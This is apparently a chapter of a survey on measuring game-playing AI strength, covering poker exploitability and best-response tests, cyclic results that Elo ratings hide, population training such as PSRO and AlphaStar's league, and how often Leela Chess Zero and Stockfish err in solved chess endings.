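Most of the speedup comes from organising the calculation around what both players can see. At any point, the responder needs to know how likely the opponent is to have reached it with each of up to 1,326 private hands. These probabilities hardly depend on the responder's own cards, so the program looks them up once for all the responder's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength made scoring the final positions 7.7 times faster, because the program no longer had to compare every pair of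 hands. Treating equivalent suits as one shrank the tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work splits into 24,570 parts that can run in parallel.

They measured exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, a scale on which folding every hand loses 750. Here are some of the programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with their results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry:

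| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean, yet a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO lost only 9 to Rockhopper, but a best response would win 399 from PULPO. Few real opponents would win close to these amounts, since a best response requires knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

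The calculation also revealed a problem in training. As the programs trained on a simplified game that treated similar hands as the same, their exploitability in that game kept falling, but in real hold'em it fell at first and then slowly rose. Johanson and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting, in which the program got better at the simplified game by relying on details that didn't carry over to the real one.

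### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

To avoid this problem, Cepheus learned on the full game of limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the training, which used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. Ordinary regret matching lets a bad action build up a large negative regret, and the action may then need many good rounds before the program tries it again. CFR+ never lets a regret fall below zero, so the program returns to an action as soon as it proves useful. Bowling and colleagues also found that they could use the latest strategy directly. They computed an average strategy too, but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

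After removing symmetries, the game has $1.38\times10^{13}$ decision points. Storing the strategy and regrets would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 11. Training ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each and went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, using about 900 core-years.

The best possible opponent would win, on average, 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the final strategy. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved" because a human lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish this from zero. They imagine somebody playing the best response without a mistake at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. A single hand's result typically varies by about 5 big blinds, so the chance error in the lifetime average is $5/\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}$, or 0.64 thousandths. A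 player with a true edge of 1 thousandth would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

This result is weaker than an exact solution, but it holds against every possible opponent. It also puts the value of the game, which is the dealer's average win when both players play perfectly, between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Bowling and colleagues then played older programs against Cepheus. Polaris, which narrowly beat professionals in 2008, loses 235 to its best response but only about 22 to Cepheus. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost slightly less to Cepheus, 19, although its exploitability was 441. Someone choosing between the two programs by these matches would have picked the more exploitable one. Measuring such small losses took two million hands per pairing. An ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a margin of error of 31, which is larger than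 either loss.

Even near-perfect play wins little from these programs because it doesn't adapt to its opponent. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. One is a move that loses money even against an equilibrium player, such as folding a hand that can't lose. The other is making reasonable moves with the wrong frequency, like throwing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium player profits only from the first kind, while a best response profits from both.

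### Lower bounds for no-limit poker

No-limit hold'em allows so many bet sizes that even the faster calculation is infeasible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, replaced the best response with a much simpler opponent called *local best response*. It has access to the program's strategy, so after every move it can update the exact probability of each hand the program might hold. It compares its options by assuming that, unless the program folds at once, both players will check or call for the rest of the hand.

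For a raise of size $a$, it estimates the average gain as

$$fP+(1-f)\left[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\right].$$

Here $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the amount needed to call, $f$ is the probability that the program folds and $w$ is the responder's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and the responder's hand has a 30 percent chance of winning. Checking is worth $0.3\times10=3$. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60 percent of the time, and the responder wins 20 percent of the time when it doesn't fold, the bet is worth $6+0.4\times(4-8)=4.4$, so the responder bluffs.

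Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in the 2016 competition. In matches between the top three programs, every margin was under 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but local best response won between 3,300 and 5,060 thousandths per hand against the four tested programs. Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand.

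Much of these losses came from merging similar hands during training. Local best response won 407 or more from every program even when it could only call or fold. Keeping all the hands separate didn't solve the problem, because the program then had to consider far fewer bet sizes. One such program lost 2,403 when local best response used bet sizes that the program hadn't trained on.

The test can also fail, as it did against that program when the responder used only the bet sizes from the program's training. The responder lost 536, although an exact calculation showed that a true best response limited to those sizes would have won 90. Local best response follows the rules of poker, so it can never average more than the true best response. Its winnings therefore give a *lower bound* on exploitability, apart from sampling error, but a loss gives no useful bound. Moravčík and colleagues reported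 that local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350. This is encouraging, since the same test had exposed weaknesses in every earlier program, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is small.

The responder can also learn, because finding a best response to a program's fixed strategy is an ordinary single-player learning problem. Timbers and colleagues trained a responder with a neural network and tree search, much as AlphaZero trains. In each simulation, the search draws a possible hand for the program, using the probabilities implied by the program's strategy and its moves so far.

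They tested it in limit hold'em against simple strategies with known exploitability. Against a player who moves at random, the learned responder found 99 percent of the available winnings, compared with 65 percent for local best response. Against a player who always calls, the learned responder found only 69 percent. Local best response found 99 percent because it assumes that its opponent will always call.

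Learning a best response takes much longer than calculating one exactly, where both are possible. In Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, the calculation takes 30 microseconds and learning takes 150 seconds. However, learning requires no knowledge of poker and works in games too large for exact calculation. It gives only a lower bound on what the best opponent could win, since a responder that stops improving may have missed a better strategy.

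### Why playing more hands against people doesn't settle it

Luck makes even an ordinary match hard to interpret. Claudico lost heavily to professionals, by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 80,000 hands, yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's own no-limit experiments, the result of one hand typically varied by 13 big blinds. At that rate, the chance error over 80,000 hands is about 46 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about half of Claudico's loss.

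AIVAT removes much of this luck. Suppose a program's average result before the deal is 0, and it is dealt a hand that should win 2 big blinds on average. If it goes on to win 5, AIVAT subtracts the 2 and records 3. If it is dealt a hand that should lose 2, AIVAT adds 2. It makes similar corrections for the public cards and for the program's own random choices, whose probabilities the researchers know. It also averages over the other hands the program might have held, because the opponent couldn't see the program's hand and would have acted the same way.

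Every correction averages to zero even if the estimates behind it are poor, so no player can improve their score by exploiting the method. Poor estimates only leave more luck in the result. Using rough estimates from a very small version of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68 percent, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands. This matters because matches against people are long and expensive. Libratus's match took 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026).

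AIVAT gives a better estimate of how the program does against the people who played it. If none of them found the program's main weakness, that weakness doesn't affect the result, however many hands they played. A worst-case calculation covers every reply at every decision, including replies no professional would think of trying.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Exact calculation of exploitability is still limited to games of moderate size, such as the five that Rudolph and colleagues used in 2025. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of hidden-information games used to train programs, reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker but evaluates two-player hold'em programs by their results in matches.

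*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports both a match result and a local best response test for a no-limit program. Over 900,000 hands, the program finished ahead of Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 13.5 thousandths per hand with a margin of error of 36.7, which is effectively a tie. The local best response value was −1,622.7, with a margin of 158.9. If this counts the responder's winnings, as Lisý and Bowling do, the responder lost and the test found no weakness. If it counts the program's winnings in the same units, the program lost about twice as much as it would by folding every hand. The tie with Slumbot is compatible with both readings.

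*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, against opponents trained to exploit it. In a small three-player version, these opponents won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, although the opponents may also learn less well when they seldom win.

Provost and colleagues offer a public test for no-limit programs, with AIVAT built in. Programs play against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that beat Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Provost and colleagues tested language models over 5,000 hands each, and the best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 thousandths per hand. Two months later, in *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) reduced GPT-5.5's loss from 132 to 57 by giving it expert advice chosen for each situation, and they described the result as expert-level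 play.

These figures show how much the models lose to one opponent that never adapts. Provost and colleagues say their test measures only moves that lose money against equilibrium play, and misses moves made too often or too rarely. They suspect language models are highly exploitable. GPT-5.3, for example, re-raised before the first public cards only with the very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. They also say GTO Wizard AI itself has "close to zero exploitability", but they work for the company that sells it and give no measurement of this.

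### Low exploitability and winning from weak players

A player who is hard to exploit doesn't necessarily win the most. Always throwing paper wins 0.3 per round from the player who favors rock, while equilibrium play wins nothing. But always throwing paper loses every round to an opponent who always throws scissors, so its exploitability is 1. Tossing a coin each round to choose between the two strategies halves both the winnings, to 0.15 per round, and the exploitability, to 0.5.

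The same thing happens in poker. When Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable strategy for Leduc poker against a poorly trained program, the strategy won only 30 percent of what a best response would have won. PULPO, one of the most exploitable programs in the 2010 competition, won the event that ranked programs by their total winnings against all entrants. Johanson and colleagues explain that its design makes it more exploitable in return for better results against weak opponents.

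Cepheus still does well against people. Bowling and colleagues sorted regular visitors to its website into five groups by skill. They used half of each person's games to rank the players and the other half to measure Cepheus's winnings, so that lucky players wouldn't look strong. Cepheus won 225 thousandths per hand from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest. It played the same strategy against both, so it probably could have won a good deal more from the weaker players.

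Recent work tries to get more of these winnings while limiting the risk. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that uses earlier hands to exploit weak play, and scores it by the fraction of a best response's winnings it achieves. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures the gain and the risk exactly in Leduc hold'em. One set of its test opponents deviates slightly from equilibrium throughout the game instead of making a single large mistake. A best response wins between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand from these opponents, but a program that misjudges its opponent and commits fully to the wrong response can become highly exploitable itself.

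## Does beating every earlier version mean a program is stronger?

Nobody can calculate a best response in chess or Go, so developers often measure progress by playing each new version against the old ones. If each version beats the one before it, version 50 is certain to beat version 1 only if results are *transitive*, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on this assumption. If results are *nontransitive* and run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each new version can beat the one before it and the program can still end up back where it started.

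### How a rating hides a circle

Suppose program A beats B in 70 percent of their games, B beats C in 70 percent, and C beats A in 70 percent. If every pair plays equally often, each program wins half its games. Elo ratings settle where each program's predicted total wins match its actual total, so all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50 percent win rate in every pairing, when the actual rate is 70 percent for one side.

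Now add an exact copy of C, which also plays everybody equally often:

| Program | Wins before | Rating before | Wins after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1500 | 43% | 1465 |
| B | 50% | 1500 | 57% | 1535 |
| C | 50% | 1500 | 50% | 1500 |
| Copy of C | – | – | 50% | 1500 |

B is now rated 70 points above A, although all the players play as they did before. At that rating difference, B should win 60 percent of its games against A, but it loses 70 percent. With a thousand copies of C, B's lead would be nearly 300 points. Near-copies are common in self-play because successive versions of a program often play alike.

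### Separating ratings from cycles

In their 2018 work on evaluation, Balduzzi and colleagues show how to measure what the ratings miss. They convert each win probability $p_{ij}$ into log-odds,

$$a_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}},$$

so that 50 percent becomes 0, 70 percent becomes +0.85 and 30 percent becomes −0.85. Any table of such numbers for $n$ programs splits into two parts:

$$a_{ij}=(r_i-r_j)+c_{ij},\qquad r_i=\frac1n\sum_j a_{ij}.$$

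The first part is the difference between two programs' ratings, where a program's rating is its average log-odds. In the second, cyclic part, each program's advantages and disadvantages add up to zero. Ratings can account for the whole table only if $a_{ij}+a_{jk}+a_{ki}=0$ for every three programs. In the circle of A, B and C, this sum is 2.54 and all the ratings are zero, so the table is entirely cyclic.

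Balduzzi and colleagues predict results when there are cycles by giving each program two numbers, $x$ and $y$, in addition to its rating. They add $x_iy_j-y_ix_j$ to the rating difference between programs $i$ and $j$. If $x$ and $y$ are treated as coordinates on a plane, a program gains an advantage over opponents that lie anticlockwise from it. Rock, paper and scissors would be three points evenly spaced around a circle.

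In a comparison of eight Go programs, seven of them variants of AlphaGo, three formed a cycle, with each tending to beat one of the other two and lose to the other. The three were a version of AlphaGo with only the value network, a version with only the policy network, and an independent program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual wins | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
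| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. The new method's improvement over Elo is less impressive than it looks, because the method uses 24 numbers to describe eight programs that have only 28 pairings between them.

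A large cyclic part also doesn't prove that there is a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 percent of the time, while B beats C 99 percent of the time. There is no cycle, because A beats both of the others, but B gets a much higher rating than A because of its score against C. The cyclic part then has to offset this error. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) proves that a related method can, in rare cases, split a perfectly transitive table into nothing but cyclic parts. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are mostly transitive, and that the flaw in Elo is the assumption that advantages add up.

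### Choosing which opponents count

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a score that copies can't distort. It is based on a game in which two people each pick a program from the table, or a random mixture of programs, and each person's payoff is the log-odds of their pick beating the other's. The game is zero-sum, and its equilibrium gives every program a weight. A program's *Nash average* is its average log-odds against opponents, using these weights. In the circle, each program has a weight of one third. When the copy of C is added, C and the copy each get a weight of one sixth, and every program still scores zero.

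However, a tiny change in results can make the score jump. In an example adapted from theirs, A beats B 82 percent of the time, B beats C 82 percent of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1 percent of its games against A, the three form a circle and all score zero. If A wins 50.1 percent instead, nobody beats A, so A gets all the weight and B's score drops to −1.5, equivalent to winning 18 percent of its games. It would take about a million games between A and C to tell the two cases apart.

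The weights also depend on which programs are in the table. If the table contains rock and paper but not scissors, paper gets all the weight. Once one program has all the weight, results against the others stop counting, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know how a program does against ordinary opponents.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a rating that copies of a strategy can't distort, even in games with many players whose interests partly overlap. The rating starts from a joint plan that no player would gain by abandoning for a fixed strategy, and scores each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that Elo predicts results well even though real game data violate its assumptions. Elo is therefore a reasonable choice for a varied pool of players, but copies can still distort it.

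### Do cycles disappear near the top?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that cycles are most common among middling players. There are many ways to be mediocre, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, but few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everybody. A plot of strategies with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width resembles a spinning top.

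"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist by constructing strange strategies. In Go, each player first fills half the board in an order that encodes a name. Both then look up the two names in a shared list of who is supposed to win, and the chosen loser resigns. There are at least $2^{1000}$ possible names and the list can contain any pattern of results, so Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Real players don't play like this, so we can learn little from the proof about the cycles that training will run into.

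To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues tested nine games: noughts and crosses, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For all but StarCraft II, they generated about 1,000 programs per game from standard search methods, varying the search depth from 0 to 9 moves or the number of simulations from 10 to 1,000. They created as many as 50 copies of each program, with different random choices, and included programs designed to lose.

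They then sorted the programs by *Nash clustering*. The programs used in the equilibrium of the whole table form the first cluster. They removed those programs, took the equilibrium of the remaining table to get the second, and so on. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three, while programs in a strict order of strength form clusters of one. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the sequence.

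The sampling may have helped to produce this shape. The depth-limited programs moved at random when their search didn't reach the end of the game. In noughts and crosses, a nine-move search always reaches the end, so the 50 copies would all play alike. Czarnecki and colleagues removed duplicates, which leaves few programs at the top whatever the game's real structure. But they also made one check without sampling, and found that the length of cycle their proof guarantees in noughts and crosses falls rapidly as search depth increases.

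The StarCraft sample has a different problem, which the paper acknowledges. It consists of 900 players from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program. Later players had trained to beat the earlier ones, so the earliest look as if they were designed to lose. The shape may therefore reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

Some games don't fit the hypothesis. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, clusters keep growing towards the top because the best play mixes a huge number of arrangements. Kuhn poker appears to behave the same way. Czarnecki and colleagues say Blotto was invented for study rather than enjoyment, but hidden information could also make strong players mix strategies in popular games.

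In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in human games from two chess websites. They divided players into rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and counted clusters and three-way cycles. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year they studied. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the larger site, or about 11.5 million over eight years, although they describe the data as over a billion games.

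Their result is about groups of people, since each band includes thousands of players with different styles. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used Elo's prediction instead. These gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where few people play. Elo's predictions can't form a cycle, so the method could produce some of the narrowing at both ends. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

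### Training against a population

If cycles are widest at middling skill, a program is most likely to get caught in one while it is still improving. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this by starting with a population of the weakest of their sampled programs and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost every run reached the strongest program.

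Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) describe a general way to build such a population, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO keeps every strategy it has trained and a table of their results against each other. At each step, it uses the table to calculate a weight for each strategy, trains a new strategy to beat that weighted mixture, and adds the new strategy to the table.

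In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next response is scissors. Naive self-play would then go back to rock, but this process stops because the population now contains all three strategies, and no new strategy can beat the equilibrium of playing each a third of the time.

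Several older methods are special cases with particular choices of weights. Putting all the weight on the latest strategy means always training against the newest opponent. Weighting all past strategies equally gives fictitious play, and using equilibrium weights gives *double oracle*. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a program trained only against the equilibrium can be unprepared for situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so they also give every strategy some minimum weight.

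They compared PSRO with a neural-network version of fictitious play in Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first and won more from a fixed set of weaker opponents, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable. Balduzzi and colleagues found in 2019 that, in two games of dividing resources, equal weights and equilibrium weights did about equally well, and both did far better than plain self-play. A variant that encouraged each program to specialise in its strengths did better still. Researchers are still developing PSRO, as in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

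### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources and build armies in real time without seeing most of what the opponent does, which makes it a hard test for these ideas. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained for 44 days in a *league* of 12 learning programs, which regularly saved frozen copies of themselves as opponents. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

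Three of the learners were *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races. They played 35 percent of their games against current main agents and 50 percent against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15 percent were mostly against past exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat. Difficult past players were chosen more often, each with a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the probability that the agent beats that player. With $p=2$, three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time would get 1, 28 and 71 percent of the games. If past players were chosen uniformly, an agent could fail to learn to counter a rare strategy that always beats it, because losing to one opponent in 900 barely changes its average result.

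Three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents. When a main exploiter won more than 70 percent of its games against all three main agents, or reached its training time limit, a copy was saved to the league and the exploiter was reset to the network trained to imitate human players. Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter were meant to expose weaknesses that the main agents would then have to fix, so they didn't have to be good all-round players.

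Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in shorter runs with one map and one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents for main agents, with no exploiters:

| Opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring hard ones | 1273 | 70% |
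| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play alone came within 21 points of the best rating, but on average over training, the program's toughest past version beat it more than half the time. A developer who looked only at ratings would have missed this. Training only against past versions kept the program from forgetting how to beat them, but it learned much more slowly.

Adding exploiters to the half-and-half scheme improved it further. A second measure, relative population performance, compares the equilibrium mixture of a whole league with that of another population:

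| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so the ratings may favour agents that had practised against similar opponents. In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3,000,000 three-way cycles involving at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of possible trios with an exploiter can explain only part of this difference. Even if main agents made up only a tenth of the league, about one trio in 1,000 would consist entirely of main agents, but only about one cycle in 15,000 did.

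The league also depended heavily on human games. Without any human data, training reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of StarCraft's "very easy" built-in opponent. This is partly because a new strategy may need thousands of correct actions before it wins a game, and random experiments almost never produce them.

The finished main agents played on the official StarCraft server and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Their opponents had no part in the league, so the result doesn't rely on AlphaStar's internal ratings. But the agents played anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test doesn't measure how AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

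### What AlphaGo Zero's rating curve can show

AlphaGo Zero had no league of exploiters. Its rating rose smoothly during training, but most of the opponents used to calculate that rating were other versions of AlphaGo. The rise is good evidence that later networks did better against these opponents, but weaker evidence that they would do better against others. This is because, as Balduzzi and colleagues warn, a program that seems to lose to everybody may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock seems worse than paper to someone who has never seen scissors.

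AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals, but inferring that Zero is stronger than those professionals also assumes transitivity. Transitivity failed among some earlier programs. The value-network version of AlphaGo usually beat the policy-network version, which won practically every game against Zen, yet Zen usually beat the value-network version. Those two versions each lacked one of AlphaGo's two networks and were much weaker than Master, so a reversal that large is less likely at AlphaGo Zero's level, especially if the spinning-top hypothesis is right.

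The best evidence that self-play makes programs stronger is that they also beat opponents other than their own earlier versions. AlphaZero beat Stockfish and Elmo, which other people had built by different methods, and earlier AlphaGo programs beat some of the world's best players. If self-play had only cycled through strategies without improving, its programs would have been unlikely to beat these opponents, so the improvement was real. These wins still don't rule out a cycle involving a kind of opponent that nobody had tried. Researchers later found one in Go, where the superhuman program KataGo loses to an adversary program that human amateurs can beat.

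## How many mistakes do learned players make where perfect play is known?

Match results give only a minimum number of mistakes, so wins over Stockfish and the best human Go players don't show how close self-play programs came to perfect play. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of their 1,000 games, and one side won the other 161. If perfect chess is a draw, there was at least one mistake in each of the 161 decisive games. If it is a win for one side, that side made at least one mistake in each of the 839 draws.

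Researchers need the exact value of each position to count mistakes properly. They have these values for chess endings with few pieces and for several smaller games.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Computers solve chess endings by *retrograde analysis*, working backwards from the end as in the four-counter game. For a king and queen against a king, a program lists every legal position and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program has to solve those endings first.

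The finished table is called a *tablebase*. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), much of the strength of Chinook, the champion checkers program, came from a table of endings with up to eight pieces. Chess tables grow very quickly with each extra piece. The complete free tablebases cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the seven-piece set, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof's announcement on the chess website Lichess. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so the tables cover only its last phase.

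### Proving the result of the opening

Solving larger games requires a search forwards from the opening. A proof that one player can win needs only one winning move at each of that player's turns, but it must cover every possible reply. If every position has ten legal moves and the game lasts ten moves, there are $10^{10}$ possible games, but such a proof contains only $10^5$ of them. The saving depends on trying the right moves first, so a good evaluation makes the search much shorter.

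A game is *weakly solved* if we know the value of the opening position and a practical way for each side to secure it. It is *strongly solved* if we know the value of every position that can arise. (Nash's argument about Hex achieves neither, since it proves which player can win without showing how.) Checkers has been weakly solved since 2007, when Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play leads to a draw by searching forwards from the opening until they reached positions in an endgame table.

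Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved the same result for Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs on an 8×8 board. He used Edax, a strong Othello program, to predict the score of all 2,958,551 distinct positions that remain after ten moves. From these he picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the opening is a draw. He then proved all these predictions by searching from about 1.5 billion later positions. The calculation examined about $1.5\times10^{18}$ positions, fewer than one in a billion of the estimated $10^{28}$ possible positions.

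Takizawa's program never loses from the opening position, but it may only draw even if its opponent blunders, because the proof did not require finding the moves that punish the blunder.

### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, discuss the top programs for awari, a traditional game in which players move seeds around two rows of pits. A complete table of the game showed that the programs, Marvin and Softwari, chose a correct move only 82 and 87 percent of the time, respectively, although people had assumed that they hardly ever made mistakes.

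In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero in the same way. They used every distinct position in nine three- and four-piece endings, except those where all moves lead to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

Leela played each position with its network alone and with a tree search. The results for 1,600 simulations come from Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis on the same experiments:

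| Pieces besides the kings | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | 400 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
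| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |

Across all four-piece endings, the network alone made a mistake in about one position in 430. With 400 simulations the rate fell to one in 29,000, and with 1,600 it fell to one in 230,000. Training mattered as much as search. A network from an early stage of Leela's training got 10 percent of the same positions wrong. Even with 400 simulations, it made more than three times as many mistakes as the fully trained network without any search.

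The network did worst at distances from checkmate that few positions share, even when the mate was close, so its mistakes weren't concentrated in the positions that take longest to win. Leela's training had probably included few such positions, though Haque and colleagues didn't check this. With queen against rook, for example, only about 3 percent of positions are draws, and the network misplayed 2 percent of those draws. Search corrected the mistakes near checkmate and left only some in positions where the win or loss was far off.

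Leela did worse with five pieces. Haque took a 1 percent sample of positions with queen and rook against queen, an ending whose longest win takes 66 moves. The network alone made mistakes in 1.9 percent of them. With 1,600 simulations, it made mistakes in 0.028 percent, about 65 times the rate for four pieces. In won positions the rate was 0.011 percent. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, a player who had to find 66 good moves in a row would miss the win about once in 140 games.

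A program could also avoid every mistake in this sense and still fail to win. It could shuffle its pieces without getting closer to mate until the opponent could claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Haque and colleagues do not say how often Leela does this.

### Wrong evaluations and wrong moves

Leela's evaluations were often far off in positions where it played correctly. In one queen-against-queen ending, one move wins and another only draws. Leela evaluated the position after the winning move at 0.35, when its true value is 1, and the position after the drawing move at 0.01. The network alone had given the drawing move a slightly higher probability, but after a few simulations the search favored the winning move because its evaluation was higher.

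A much smaller error in the wrong direction can turn a win into a draw. In an ending with one pawn each, Leela evaluated the position after a winning pawn move at 0.11 and the position after a drawing king move at 0.15. The network alone would have played the pawn move. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela switched to the king move, because the search relies more on the evaluations as it continues. It needed about 2,700 simulations to look far enough ahead to find the win and return to the pawn move. In one five-piece position, Leela started with a winning move but chose drawing moves from its 37th simulation until after its 80,000th.

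### Stockfish makes different mistakes

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the comparison to Stockfish and to more endings, with a 1 percent sample of the five-piece positions. These are some of the error rates when each program chose its move without search:

| Pieces besides the kings | Perfect result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
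| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |

Leela made fewer mistakes in most four-piece endings, and Stockfish made fewer in most five-piece endings. Over all endings, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of won positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 percent for Leela. Searching 400 positions sharply reduced both programs' mistakes in the four endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it, and Leela still made fewer.

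With queen and rook against a lone pawn, 87 percent of Stockfish's mistakes came when the pawn was under attack. Human players rarely miss the chance to take such a pawn. Based on the published counts, Stockfish went wrong in about 0.4 percent of positions where the pawn was under attack and 0.08 percent of those where it was safe. With a rook against a pawn, however, both programs made most of their mistakes when the pawn was safe.

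These figures don't describe the programs at their best, because Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850. Stockfish is also built to search millions of positions, so a test without search leaves out most of its strength. Leela's error rate with queen against queen was about six times what Haque and colleagues had found with a different network and settings.

### From endgames to whole games

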